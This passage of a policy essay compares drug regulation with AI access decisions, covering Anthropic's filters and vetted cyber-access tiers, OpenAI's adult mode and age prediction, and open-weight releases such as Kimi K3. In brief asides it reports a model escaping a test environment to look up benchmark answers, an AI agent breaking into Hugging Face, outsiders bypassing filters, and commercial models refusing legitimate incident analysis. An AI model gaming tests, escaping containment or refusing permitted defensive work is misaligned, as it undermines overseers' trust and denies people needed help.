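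Some of that evidence is easy to collect when the filter starts out strict, because the developer can see which requests it blocked and annoyed users complain. Missed harmful requests are far harder to find, because they look like any other conversation the filter let through, and someone who got help with an attack won't report it. Drug regulators had the same problem with codeine, because most of the harm never reached their database. A developer that responds mainly to complaints will tend to loosen the filter too far unless it also searches for what the filter misses.

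### Vetted access as a partial loosening

Vetted access lets a developer loosen a filter for some users and keep it in place for the rest. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 companies access to Mythos Preview. Since 6 October, its *Cyber Verification Program* has offered newer Mythos models in three tiers of access. Anyone who does security research can apply for the lowest tier with a paid account and a passport.

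| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
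| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All applicants describe their work and verify their identity. Individuals need an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants must show that they do this work, for example with a recognised accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A small testing firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its services, employs two certified testers and can produce a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications together with the US government.

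These checks are harder to cheat than the online questionnaire for nonprescription statins. But a passport proves who someone is and is only weak evidence of what they intend to do. A criminal with no record could pass the check for Defense Access, and so could an honest employee who later turns dishonest.

Stolen accounts are also a concern for Anthropic, especially since outsiders reached the restricted model in April. Defense applicants must attest that they use multi-factor login and replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. The programme will ban long-lived keys on 15 December. The higher tiers also require background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic enforces some of these requirements automatically, by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply, but takes the applicant's word for others.

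Verified users still can't use the models for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or physical damage, and the biology filter stays on. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some organisations can keep their existing exemptions from data retention. This is a serious gap because Anthropic has less data to examine from accounts that also have looser filters. The company plans to close the gap by automatically monitoring data that customers store in their own cloud systems.

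Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. The programme's rules don't specify how serious the violation must be or how quickly Anthropic will act. They do specify that an organisation exceeding its limit of 75 or 25 users loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

Like the FDA's additional condition for nonprescription use (ACNU), the programme makes access depend on a check of each user. But a drug company must run its check exactly as the FDA approved it, while Anthropic can change its tiers at any time. Anthropic could partly make up for this by publishing how many applicants it rejects and how many users it later removes.

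A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists access to Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by 1 September. By November, Anthropic had expanded it and was inviting applications from biomedical research organisations, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

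OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for security work. When it began in February 2026, individuals could qualify by verifying their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team.

### Fable 5.2 and the pause on new releases

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as the previous model's. September's 60% reduction was only for cybersecurity, so the two figures may well not cover the same kinds of request. If they did, 100 blocks under the old filter would have become 18.

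Three weeks later Anthropic stopped general releases of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Amodei, said in an essay that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is to last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful use (WORLD, 2026, *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models*). Amodei also announced in the essay a delay in training the next model, which doesn't affect the availability of existing models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

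It may look inconsistent to call a filter strong on 9 November and hold back new models for want of better filters on 30 November. But a filter can be good enough for one model and too weak for the next. The expected harm from misuse is roughly

H = N × m × h

where N is the number of harmful requests, m is the share that the filter misses, and h is the average harm from each one that the model answers. If a new model doubles h, Anthropic has to halve m just to stay where it was. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a related point when he writes that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

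The pause makes the missing biology figure more important. If the August filter missed one harmful request in 1,000, Anthropic had plenty of room to loosen it, and its worry is about future models. If the filter missed one in ten, the company may have given up a safety margin that it now needs. Outsiders can't use a fall in fallbacks to tell which case is true.

Pausing is also much easier than tightening a filter again, because it only withholds a model that people have never used. Returning to the July filter would take answers away from patients, students and doctors who have had them since August. Australia's regulator met resistance to a similar loss of access when it tried to put codeine back on prescription. Anthropic's decision to keep Fable 5.2 available is therefore only weak evidence that the company is satisfied with the filters.

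## Age limits: Plan B and ChatGPT's adult mode

An age limit, unlike Anthropic's vetting, sorts people by a single fact, which may have little to do with the risk. In 2006, US regulators let adults buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription, but they kept an age limit on it for almost seven years, mostly against the advice of the FDA's own scientists. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults from that December. A year after that date, it had not released the feature.

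### The first application for Plan B

Plan B contains levonorgestrel, a hormone that can prevent pregnancy after sex, mainly by delaying ovulation. It works better the sooner a woman takes it, so time spent getting a prescription makes it less effective. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999. In April 2003 the manufacturer applied to sell it without a prescription to women of any age. It submitted a label comprehension study of 656 women and girls aged 12 to 50 and an actual use study with 585 participants.

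Two FDA advisory committees met jointly on 16 December 2003 and voted 28 to 0 that Plan B was safe for nonprescription use and 23 to 4 in favour of making it available without a prescription. The FDA's scientific reviewers agreed. In May 2004 Steven Galson, the acting head of the agency's drug centre, refused the application anyway. He pointed out that only 29 participants in the actual use study were aged 14 to 16 and none were younger. He argued that the agency couldn't extrapolate from older participants because girls that young might think and act differently.

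Galson was right that 29 is a small number. Even if all 29 had used the pill correctly, the true rate of mistakes at that age could have been as high as 10%. But the FDA had not asked for such data before. The Government Accountability Office reported in November 2005 that no other contraceptive had an age limit for safety reasons. Of 67 proposed switches between 1994 and 2004, Plan B was the only one the FDA refused after its advisers had recommended approval. The officials who would normally have signed the refusal disagreed with it and didn't sign.

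The likely harm from a mistake was also small. A 15-year-old who takes Plan B incorrectly may feel sick or become pregnant, but she would have been at least as likely to become pregnant without the pill.

### An age limit chosen for convenience

The manufacturer applied again in July 2004, asking to keep the prescription requirement only for girls under 16. In August 2005 the FDA's commissioner, Lester Crawford, accepted that the evidence supported sale without a prescription to women aged 17 and over. But he postponed the decision and asked the public whether the agency could legally apply different rules to the same pill depending on the buyer's age. Susan Wood, who ran the FDA's office of women's health, resigned in protest.

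On 24 August 2006 the FDA approved nonprescription sale of Plan B to people aged 18 and over. Pharmacies had to keep the pill behind the counter and check proof of age. Andrew von Eschenbach, then the acting commissioner, chose 18 rather than 17 largely because shops already checked for that age for products such as cigarettes. That made the limit easier to enforce, but no study had found that 17-year-olds used the pill less correctly than 18-year-olds.

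An age check can also turn away people who are old enough. In *Access to Emergency Contraception for Adolescents* (Wilkinson et al., 2012), callers posing as 17-year-olds phoned 943 pharmacies in five cities. A court had by then lowered the limit to 17, so the callers qualified. Staff at about a fifth of the pharmacies that had the drug in stock told them they couldn't have it at all.

### The secretary, the judge and the 11-year-olds

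In March 2009, Edward Korman, a federal judge in New York, found that political pressure had influenced the FDA. He ordered the agency to let 17-year-olds buy Plan B without a prescription and to reconsider the age limit for anyone younger.

In 2011 Teva, which by then owned the brand, applied to remove the age limit from a single-tablet version, Plan B One-Step, this time with data on younger girls. Its actual use study, later published as *An Over-the-Counter Simulation Study of a Single-Tablet Emergency Contraceptive in Young Females* (Raine et al., 2012), enrolled 345 girls aged 11 to 17 who had come to clinics for emergency contraception and gave them only the package for guidance. About nine in ten correctly judged whether the tablet was suitable for them, and about the same share of those who took it did so correctly. FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg concluded from this study and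 a label study that adolescents understood the pill was not for routine use and could take it properly without help.

On 7 December 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, overruled the FDA commissioner, Margaret Hamburg. No health secretary had publicly done this before on a drug approval. Sebelius noted that about 10% of girls can become pregnant by age 11, and objected that Teva's data did not cover all the ages at which girls would have been able to buy the pill.

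Sebelius was right that the studies had included very few of the youngest girls. But few 11-year-olds need emergency contraception, so a company could recruit for years and still not have enough of them to provide the evidence she wanted. Plan B was also safer than some other drugs that girls of 11 could buy off the shelf, such as paracetamol, which can kill in overdose.

Other objectors feared that easy access would encourage risky sex, which researchers could test. In *Direct Access to Emergency Contraception Through Pharmacies and Effect on Unintended Pregnancy and STIs*, Raine and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 2,117 women aged 15 to 24 to receive the pills in advance, to get them from a pharmacy without a prescription, or to get them from a clinic as usual. Women with easier access had no more unprotected sex or sexually transmitted infections than the clinic group. They also had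 no fewer pregnancies, which disappointed supporters of the switch.

In April 2013 Korman called Sebelius's decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent" and gave the FDA 30 days to remove the limit. The agency lowered it to 15 while the government appealed. The government dropped its appeal in June, and on the 20th the FDA approved Plan B One-Step for sale to anyone.

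Removing the age limit completely also went slightly beyond the data, since so few of the youngest girls had taken part in any study. But keeping the limit went much further beyond the data, because it withheld the pill from 15- and 16-year-olds, for whom the evidence was good, because of concerns about 11-year-olds, who would rarely buy it.

### Altman's announcement

With ChatGPT, the decision to loosen restrictions came before the evidence. On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He added that in December it would also allow erotica for verified adults, under a principle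 of treating "adult users like adults".

The post offered no data. Thirteen days later, OpenAI published results for an updated model that it had introduced on 3 October. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's rules in each area:

| Topic | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
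| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

More than 170 clinicians and other experts contributed to the work. Outside experts reviewed over 1,800 answers and found that the newer model gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones than GPT-4o.

These improvements are large but only weakly support Altman's claim. OpenAI used other AI models to grade the answers in its automated tests, and the tests measured what ChatGPT wrote, not what happened to the people who read it. The Oxford trial of medical advice found a wide gap between the two. The results also came from a model that predated the promised relaxation. They suggest that OpenAI had made its cautious chatbot better at handling distress, but not that a less cautious one would be safe.

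### Repeated postponements

OpenAI did not release adult mode in December 2025 as planned. That month Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, said to expect it in the first quarter of 2026, once the company had become better at telling adults from minors. In March OpenAI postponed it again to work on things that more users wanted. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's advisers on wellbeing had objected to the plan. Later that month, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely and said it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

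OpenAI does not seem to have abandoned the plan. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, described the feature as postponed without a date but not cancelled. The reasons it listed included the difficulty of checking ages, differing national laws, the risk of emotional dependence and competing priorities. OpenAI has announced no release since. In August, it had tightened its restrictions by adding a filter to stop graphic erotica from reaching any user, including adults.

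Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay to adult mode was due to safety and how much to a busy product schedule. Either way, it did less harm than the Plan B delay, because women who couldn't get Plan B in time risked pregnancy, whereas adults who want erotica can find it almost anywhere.

### Guessing a user's age

Most people never show ChatGPT an identity document, so OpenAI uses age prediction, which estimates their age from signals such as how they use their account. *Building Towards Age Prediction* (2025) describes the original design, in which users whose age is uncertain get the under-18 version and adults can prove their age to leave it. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), the system now keeps checking new signals after its first estimate. Adults wrongly classed as minors can verify their age through Persona, an outside company.

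The system can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI has not published how often either error occurs. In October 2026 it promised a safety report every six months but did not commit to including these error rates, as Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

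Suppose a million people use the service and 100,000 of them are minors. At a 12% error rate, the system treats 12,000 minors as adults. Suppose it also treats 5% of the 900,000 adults as minors, which is an invented figure. Then 45,000 adults end up in the teen version and make up about a third of its users. If OpenAI made the system stricter, so that it misclassified 6% of minors and 10% of adults, it would put 6,000 more minors in the teen version, along with 45,000 more adults.

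Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the adults lose. An adult who wants help with a spreadsheet may lose nothing by using the teen version, but one who wants to discuss an eating disorder frankly may have to send a selfie or a photo of their passport to a company they have never heard of.

The 12% figure is an average over all minors and is probably too low for an adult mode. Teenagers who want erotica have a reason to pass as adults, for example by using a parent's account. Altman had promised erotica only for verified adults, and a document check would stop many of the minors the prediction missed. If OpenAI instead opened the mode to everyone it predicted to be an adult, the prediction would be the only barrier.

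### A stricter version for teenagers

While adult mode was on hold, OpenAI tightened the rules for minors. It launched ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026, after criticism and legal complaints that ChatGPT had driven some users to suicide (CNA, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure*, 2026). The teen version restricts content about suicide, self-harm and sex, and the chatbot may not suggest that it has feelings (Ortutay, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, 2026). OpenAI applies it to every user it can identify as under 18 (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026), so, like adult mode, it depends on age prediction.

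In 2025, a watchdog group posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and obtained detailed plans for drug use and extreme diets from ChatGPT, often after a warning. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the new ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026 and called it an unacceptable risk, with failures in five key areas.

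On 30 October OpenAI announced further limits. ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing in their chats suggested violence. It would also give users of every age less detail about past mass attacks. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) adds that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seemed fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might pause accounts after several such chats.

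OpenAI published no figures on how often harmless-looking questions from teenagers had led to harm, or on how many people with innocent reasons to ask, such as hunters' children and crime writers, the rule would frustrate. So the tightening had as little published evidence behind it as the loosening Altman had promised a year earlier. The lack of evidence is easier to excuse for the tightening, because refusing a harmless question does less harm than answering one that leads to a shooting, but OpenAI could still measure how many harmless questions it now refuses.

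### OpenAI's test scores for under-18s

In August 2026 OpenAI published its first tests of how well its models follow the rules for teenagers. *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the system card for that month's ChatGPT models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. It gives the share of their answers that met the standard and compares it with the share for GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced.

| Topic | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
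|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

OpenAI chose hard examples, so Luna's score of 0.810 does not mean that it mishandles 19% of ordinary conversations about eating disorders. The scores are better for comparing models, but even that is difficult. OpenAI says it found no statistically significant differences from the earlier models. A rise as large as the one on eating disorders would normally be statistically insignificant only if the test had fewer than about 50 independent examples, and OpenAI doesn't say how many it had.

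A second-hand report gives GPT-6 Luna a score of 0.904 on sexual content, compared with 0.984 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's August card confirms the 0.984, but the 0.904 remains unconfirmed. If both scores came from the same test, the share of failing answers rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%.

The scores may not have come from the same test. OpenAI warns in the August card that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because it changes its policies, examples and graders. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a new title for the chapter on minors, "Safe Completions for Users Under 18", which may reflect a new way of scoring. OpenAI issued an addendum on GPT-6 Luna on 29 October. OpenAI also reports that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, applies the limits for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol.

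The August card gives a clearer reason for caution about Altman's claim. In simulated conversations with users at risk of self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 0.967 with the previous model to 0.901 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate tripled. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant. It released the model anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Even if OpenAI had mitigated the mental health risks in October 2025, it would have to show that it had done so again for each new model.

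### Adult freedom and vulnerable adults

The argument for an adult mode is that adults may lawfully read and write erotica, and a company needs a good reason to stop them. OpenAI restricted all users as if they might be in a mental health crisis, though most are not. Refusals can also send people to chatbots that have fewer safeguards and where nobody looks for signs of distress.

Critics answer that a small share of ChatGPT's users is still a lot of people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The newsletter Deepfake Watch argued that OpenAI was moving into the type of conversation most likely to cause emotional dependence without disclosing whether these numbers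 were rising or falling.

The evidence doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since people in crisis would also turn to it for help. But even with better age prediction, Altman's plan would have left some vulnerable adults unprotected. Age verification protects minors, while the restrictions he wanted to relax had been adopted to protect people in poor mental health, many of whom are adults. A 40-year-old who is losing touch with reality would pass an age check. Opill's label carried a warning that women with a history of breast cancer should not take the pill, but ChatGPT's adult mode had no published equivalent for people with a history of psychosis.

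This doesn't justify a permanent ban for everyone. OpenAI could have relaxed its rules for fiction first and kept them for chatbots that play the user's romantic partner, because a short story is less likely to replace a relationship. It could also have let users exclude themselves, as some gambling sites do.

### A trial of the relaxed chatbot

To test Altman's claim, OpenAI could have randomly assigned consenting adults to the restricted ChatGPT or the relaxed one and followed both groups for six months. This was feasible, since in early 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI had randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks and measured their loneliness and emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, though lonely people may have used it more.

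OpenAI would have had to set a ceiling before the trial, such as an increase of at most 20% in the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If that share starts at 0.15%, the formula used earlier for the biology trial gives about 314,000 people per group. That is enormous for a drug trial, but both groups together would be less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

Besides counting signs of harm in conversations, the researchers would need to give users regular questionnaires about mood, dependence and time spent with other people, because people might confide more in a warmer chatbot without being any worse off. Preferably, OpenAI's product staff wouldn't be able to see the answers. About 1,600 people per group would usually be enough to rule out an average worsening of a tenth of a standard deviation, a small change on such scales.

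The hardest question is whom to include. If the researchers excluded everyone with a history of mental illness, they would leave out the people the restrictions were meant to protect. They could begin with healthy volunteers and admit people at higher risk only if the first results were reassuring, with clinicians on call and a rule for stopping early. If the first group had started in October 2025, its results would have been ready around April 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI reportedly shelved adult mode for lack of such research.

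## Published model weights: releases that cannot be recalled

OpenAI could have ended a trial of adult mode as soon as the results looked bad, because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. A developer gives up that option when it publishes a model's weights, because it can't recall the copies or stop people from removing the model's safeguards.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what people do with the copies. When outsiders bypassed Fable 5's filters, Anthropic could cut off access and train a new filter, but both steps work only on a hosted model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says the developer's options for control are "lost permanently" after publication.

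### GPT-2 in four sizes

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can publish those of a smaller version. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued any passage of text in a plausible style. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. On 14 February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, almost nine months after the first release.

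Before publishing the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse and gave outside researchers early access to larger versions. When it published the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse", though it had seen some talk of spam and phishing. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI had built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. One finding against release was that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

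The staged release let OpenAI see how quickly others were catching up. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own replica of the full model, so by November withholding the original did little to stop capable people from getting a similar model. The staged release also gave some warning of misuse by people careless enough to discuss their plans in public.

Releasing the small versions could reveal very little about skilled propagandists, who don't post on forums, or about misuse that only the largest version made worthwhile. OpenAI couldn't even observe how people used the small versions, because people ran them privately. The credibility scores were probably the most useful evidence, and they came from a survey that didn't require OpenAI to publish anything.

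### Eleven days of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI made its Kimi K3 model available on its own service on 16 July 2026. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the weights by 27 July, and it published them that day, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 1,900 times as many as the largest GPT-2.

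The launch post lists many scores for programming and office work, but no test of whether K3 could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. It does warn that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. Moonshot released a technical report on the same day as the weights, so outsiders could not object to anything in it before the weights were public.

Two government bodies, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, tested K3 in the interval and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on a test of exploit writing, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking. It gained full control of the target in none of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on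 average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

The results were useful and mostly reassuring about how K3 compares with the best closed models. But the institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and all 41 exploit tasks concerned one component of the Chrome browser. K3 succeeded at none of them, but its true success rate could still be about 7%.

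Other problems couldn't surface in eleven days. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions after three days because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, which limited how many people could run into problems. As Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out, outsiders couldn't yet modify the model or run it themselves, so they couldn't test altered copies. In August, when anyone could already have a copy, K3 drew scrutiny because it had escaped from a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

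### What the same weights became by October

Moonshot trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October. This time it published some safety evidence first. It said it had removed hacking-related data from the training, and it measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

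| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |

The removal lowered the model's score by less than ten percentage points, while the extra training had raised it by far more. Few organisations can afford training on that scale. Still, a test of K3 in July gave little indication of what somebody could build from its weights three months later. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) makes the general point that a safety test covers only the model tested, not modified copies of it.

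Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested versions that its staff had made as dangerous as they could. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that these versions performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

Moonshot justified publishing K3.1 Pro by saying it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months. But people use those models through filters and monitoring, and nobody monitors a downloaded copy. DeepSeek's open model is the fairer comparison, and by that standard K3.1 Pro added little. Maier (2026) objected in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders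 couldn't check the comparison with closed models. Moonshot published the weights about twelve days after the launch, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November.

### Whom does withholding delay?

If dangerous people can soon get an equally good model elsewhere, keeping the weights private may mostly hold back everyone else. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this argument mathematically, using three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can steal weights or find a substitute. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

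Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ. If a developer publishes a model that adds capability q to a group, the expected gain to that group after t years, compared with withholding, is

q × e^(−λt)

The exponential term is the chance that the group would still lack a substitute. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute, so publication would newly equip a larger share of defenders. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so they would get nearly the full benefit.

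The model then adds up the benefits of access, the harm from attacks, and a one-time cost because nobody can recall the weights. Commey compares four policies, first at the baseline and then across 2,048 combinations of inputs:

| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
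| Hosted or restricted access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The finding that withholding favours attackers depends entirely on the assumption that attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. Nobody has measured either rate, as Commey acknowledges. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open models matched the hacking ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. But an open model reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, so any difference in speed has to come from theft, fake accounts and similar routes, or from defenders who can't afford the hardware.

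The ranking of policies depends not only on speed but also on the assumed order of their benefits, which Commey calls the most consequential structural assumption. Restricted access is best in 31.5% of combinations when openness brings small benefits and in 6.5% when it brings large ones. The cost of irreversibility is also an input, set at 0.38 at baseline for publication with safeguards. If it were above about 0.73, restricted access would beat immediate publication.

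The second-best score for immediate publication does not justify K3's schedule either. The leading policy at baseline gives defenders a head start of 1.72 years. At the same rates, even if Moonshot had reserved its eleven days for selected defenders, a typical defender would have had only about a 7% chance of putting protection in place before attackers found a substitute or the weights came out.

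### The case for publishing, and the reply

Researchers need a model's weights to study its internals, and some of AISI's safety research requires them. Published weights also let other companies host a model and compete on price, which lowers costs for attackers as well as legitimate users. AISI estimated that one long hacking exercise cost roughly $85 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

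Independence from a supplier is perhaps the best argument for publishing weights. Users of Claude Fable 5 lost access within hours in June 2026, and no government could have cut them off from a model on their own machines. Commey describes a more urgent case from July. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, and the company's staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept sensitive records inside the company.

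Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that attackers already have open models only months behind the best, that defenders outnumber attackers, and that American companies should publish more weights. He also thinks attackers avoid closed models because the providers watch for abuse. If he is right, publishing a better model would give attackers one that nobody monitors.

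Most of these benefits require good open models to exist, but don't require every new model to be published within days. Hugging Face's staff managed with GLM-5.2, which was weaker at hacking than K3. Toh and Jain would keep weights open for less capable models and restrict them for the most capable. The drawbacks are that researchers would study older models and small firms would still depend on a few suppliers for the best ones. But K3 gives small organisations less independence than it seems to, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it.

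Thinking Machines Lab publishes model weights and favours openness, but it also takes seriously that a release cannot be reversed. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage.

### What waiting is worth

In Commey's model, developers commit to a policy and a date at the start, so the model leaves out one reason to wait, the chance to learn something that might change their minds. Economists call this the option value of waiting, and it matters most when a decision can't be undone.

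Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is dangerous. If the model is harmless, wider access brings benefits worth 100. If it is dangerous, publishing the weights does net harm of 1,000, while hosting the model does only 50 before the developer notices and withdraws it. Six months of further testing would show whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefits from 100 to 90.

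| | Publish the weights | Loosen a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 92.5 |
| Test first | 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 | 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 |

Publishing now looks worthwhile by itself, since 45 is more than nothing, but testing first is worth almost twice as much. With the hosted model, the developer does better to go ahead and watch what happens. In general, if p is the chance of danger, c the cost of delay and L the harm, skipping the test makes sense only when

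p < c / (c + L)

In this example, the developer's remaining doubt must fall to about 1% before it publishes the weights, but only to about 17% before it hosts the model. Publishing therefore requires evidence strong enough to push that doubt about seventeen times lower. The ratio shrinks if the developer is slow to notice harm. A hosted model that did damage for years, as codeine did in Australian pharmacies, would need nearly as much evidence as published weights.

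Real tests miss some dangerous models, but even a poor test can be worth the delay. With these numbers and no false alarms, testing before publication is worthwhile if the test catches more than 19% of dangerous models.

Developers often reply that a rival will publish something similar anyway, but this reply works only if the rival's model would replace more of the harm than of the benefit. A rival's model would reduce the harm that the developer's own release adds. It would also provide many of the benefits, so less would be lost by waiting. If the added harm and the lost benefit shrink by the same proportion, the 19% doesn't change. Commey's substitution rates are meant to capture this sort of difference between how much harm and how much benefit a rival's model would replace.

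Delaying a weight release to wait for test results is useful only if bad results could change the decision. Moonshot announced its deadline for releasing K3's weights before AISI and CAISI had published their tests. If those tests had shown that K3 matched the best American models at hacking, Moonshot would have had four days to decide whether to keep its public promise. A developer that wants to learn from hosting a model before releasing its weights should announce the release date after seeing the results.

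## Where the comparison between drugs and AI holds and where it fails

The comparison between drugs and AI is weakest for models with published weights, because a regulator can at least try to collect a dangerous drug. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections, after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of AI models, recounts how the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered the remaining 234 gallons. The comparison works better for models that a developer hosts, though it still fails in several ways.

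### What the two decisions share

Restrictions on drugs and on AI both burden users, such as women who needed Plan B quickly and students who wanted Fable 5's help with biology homework.

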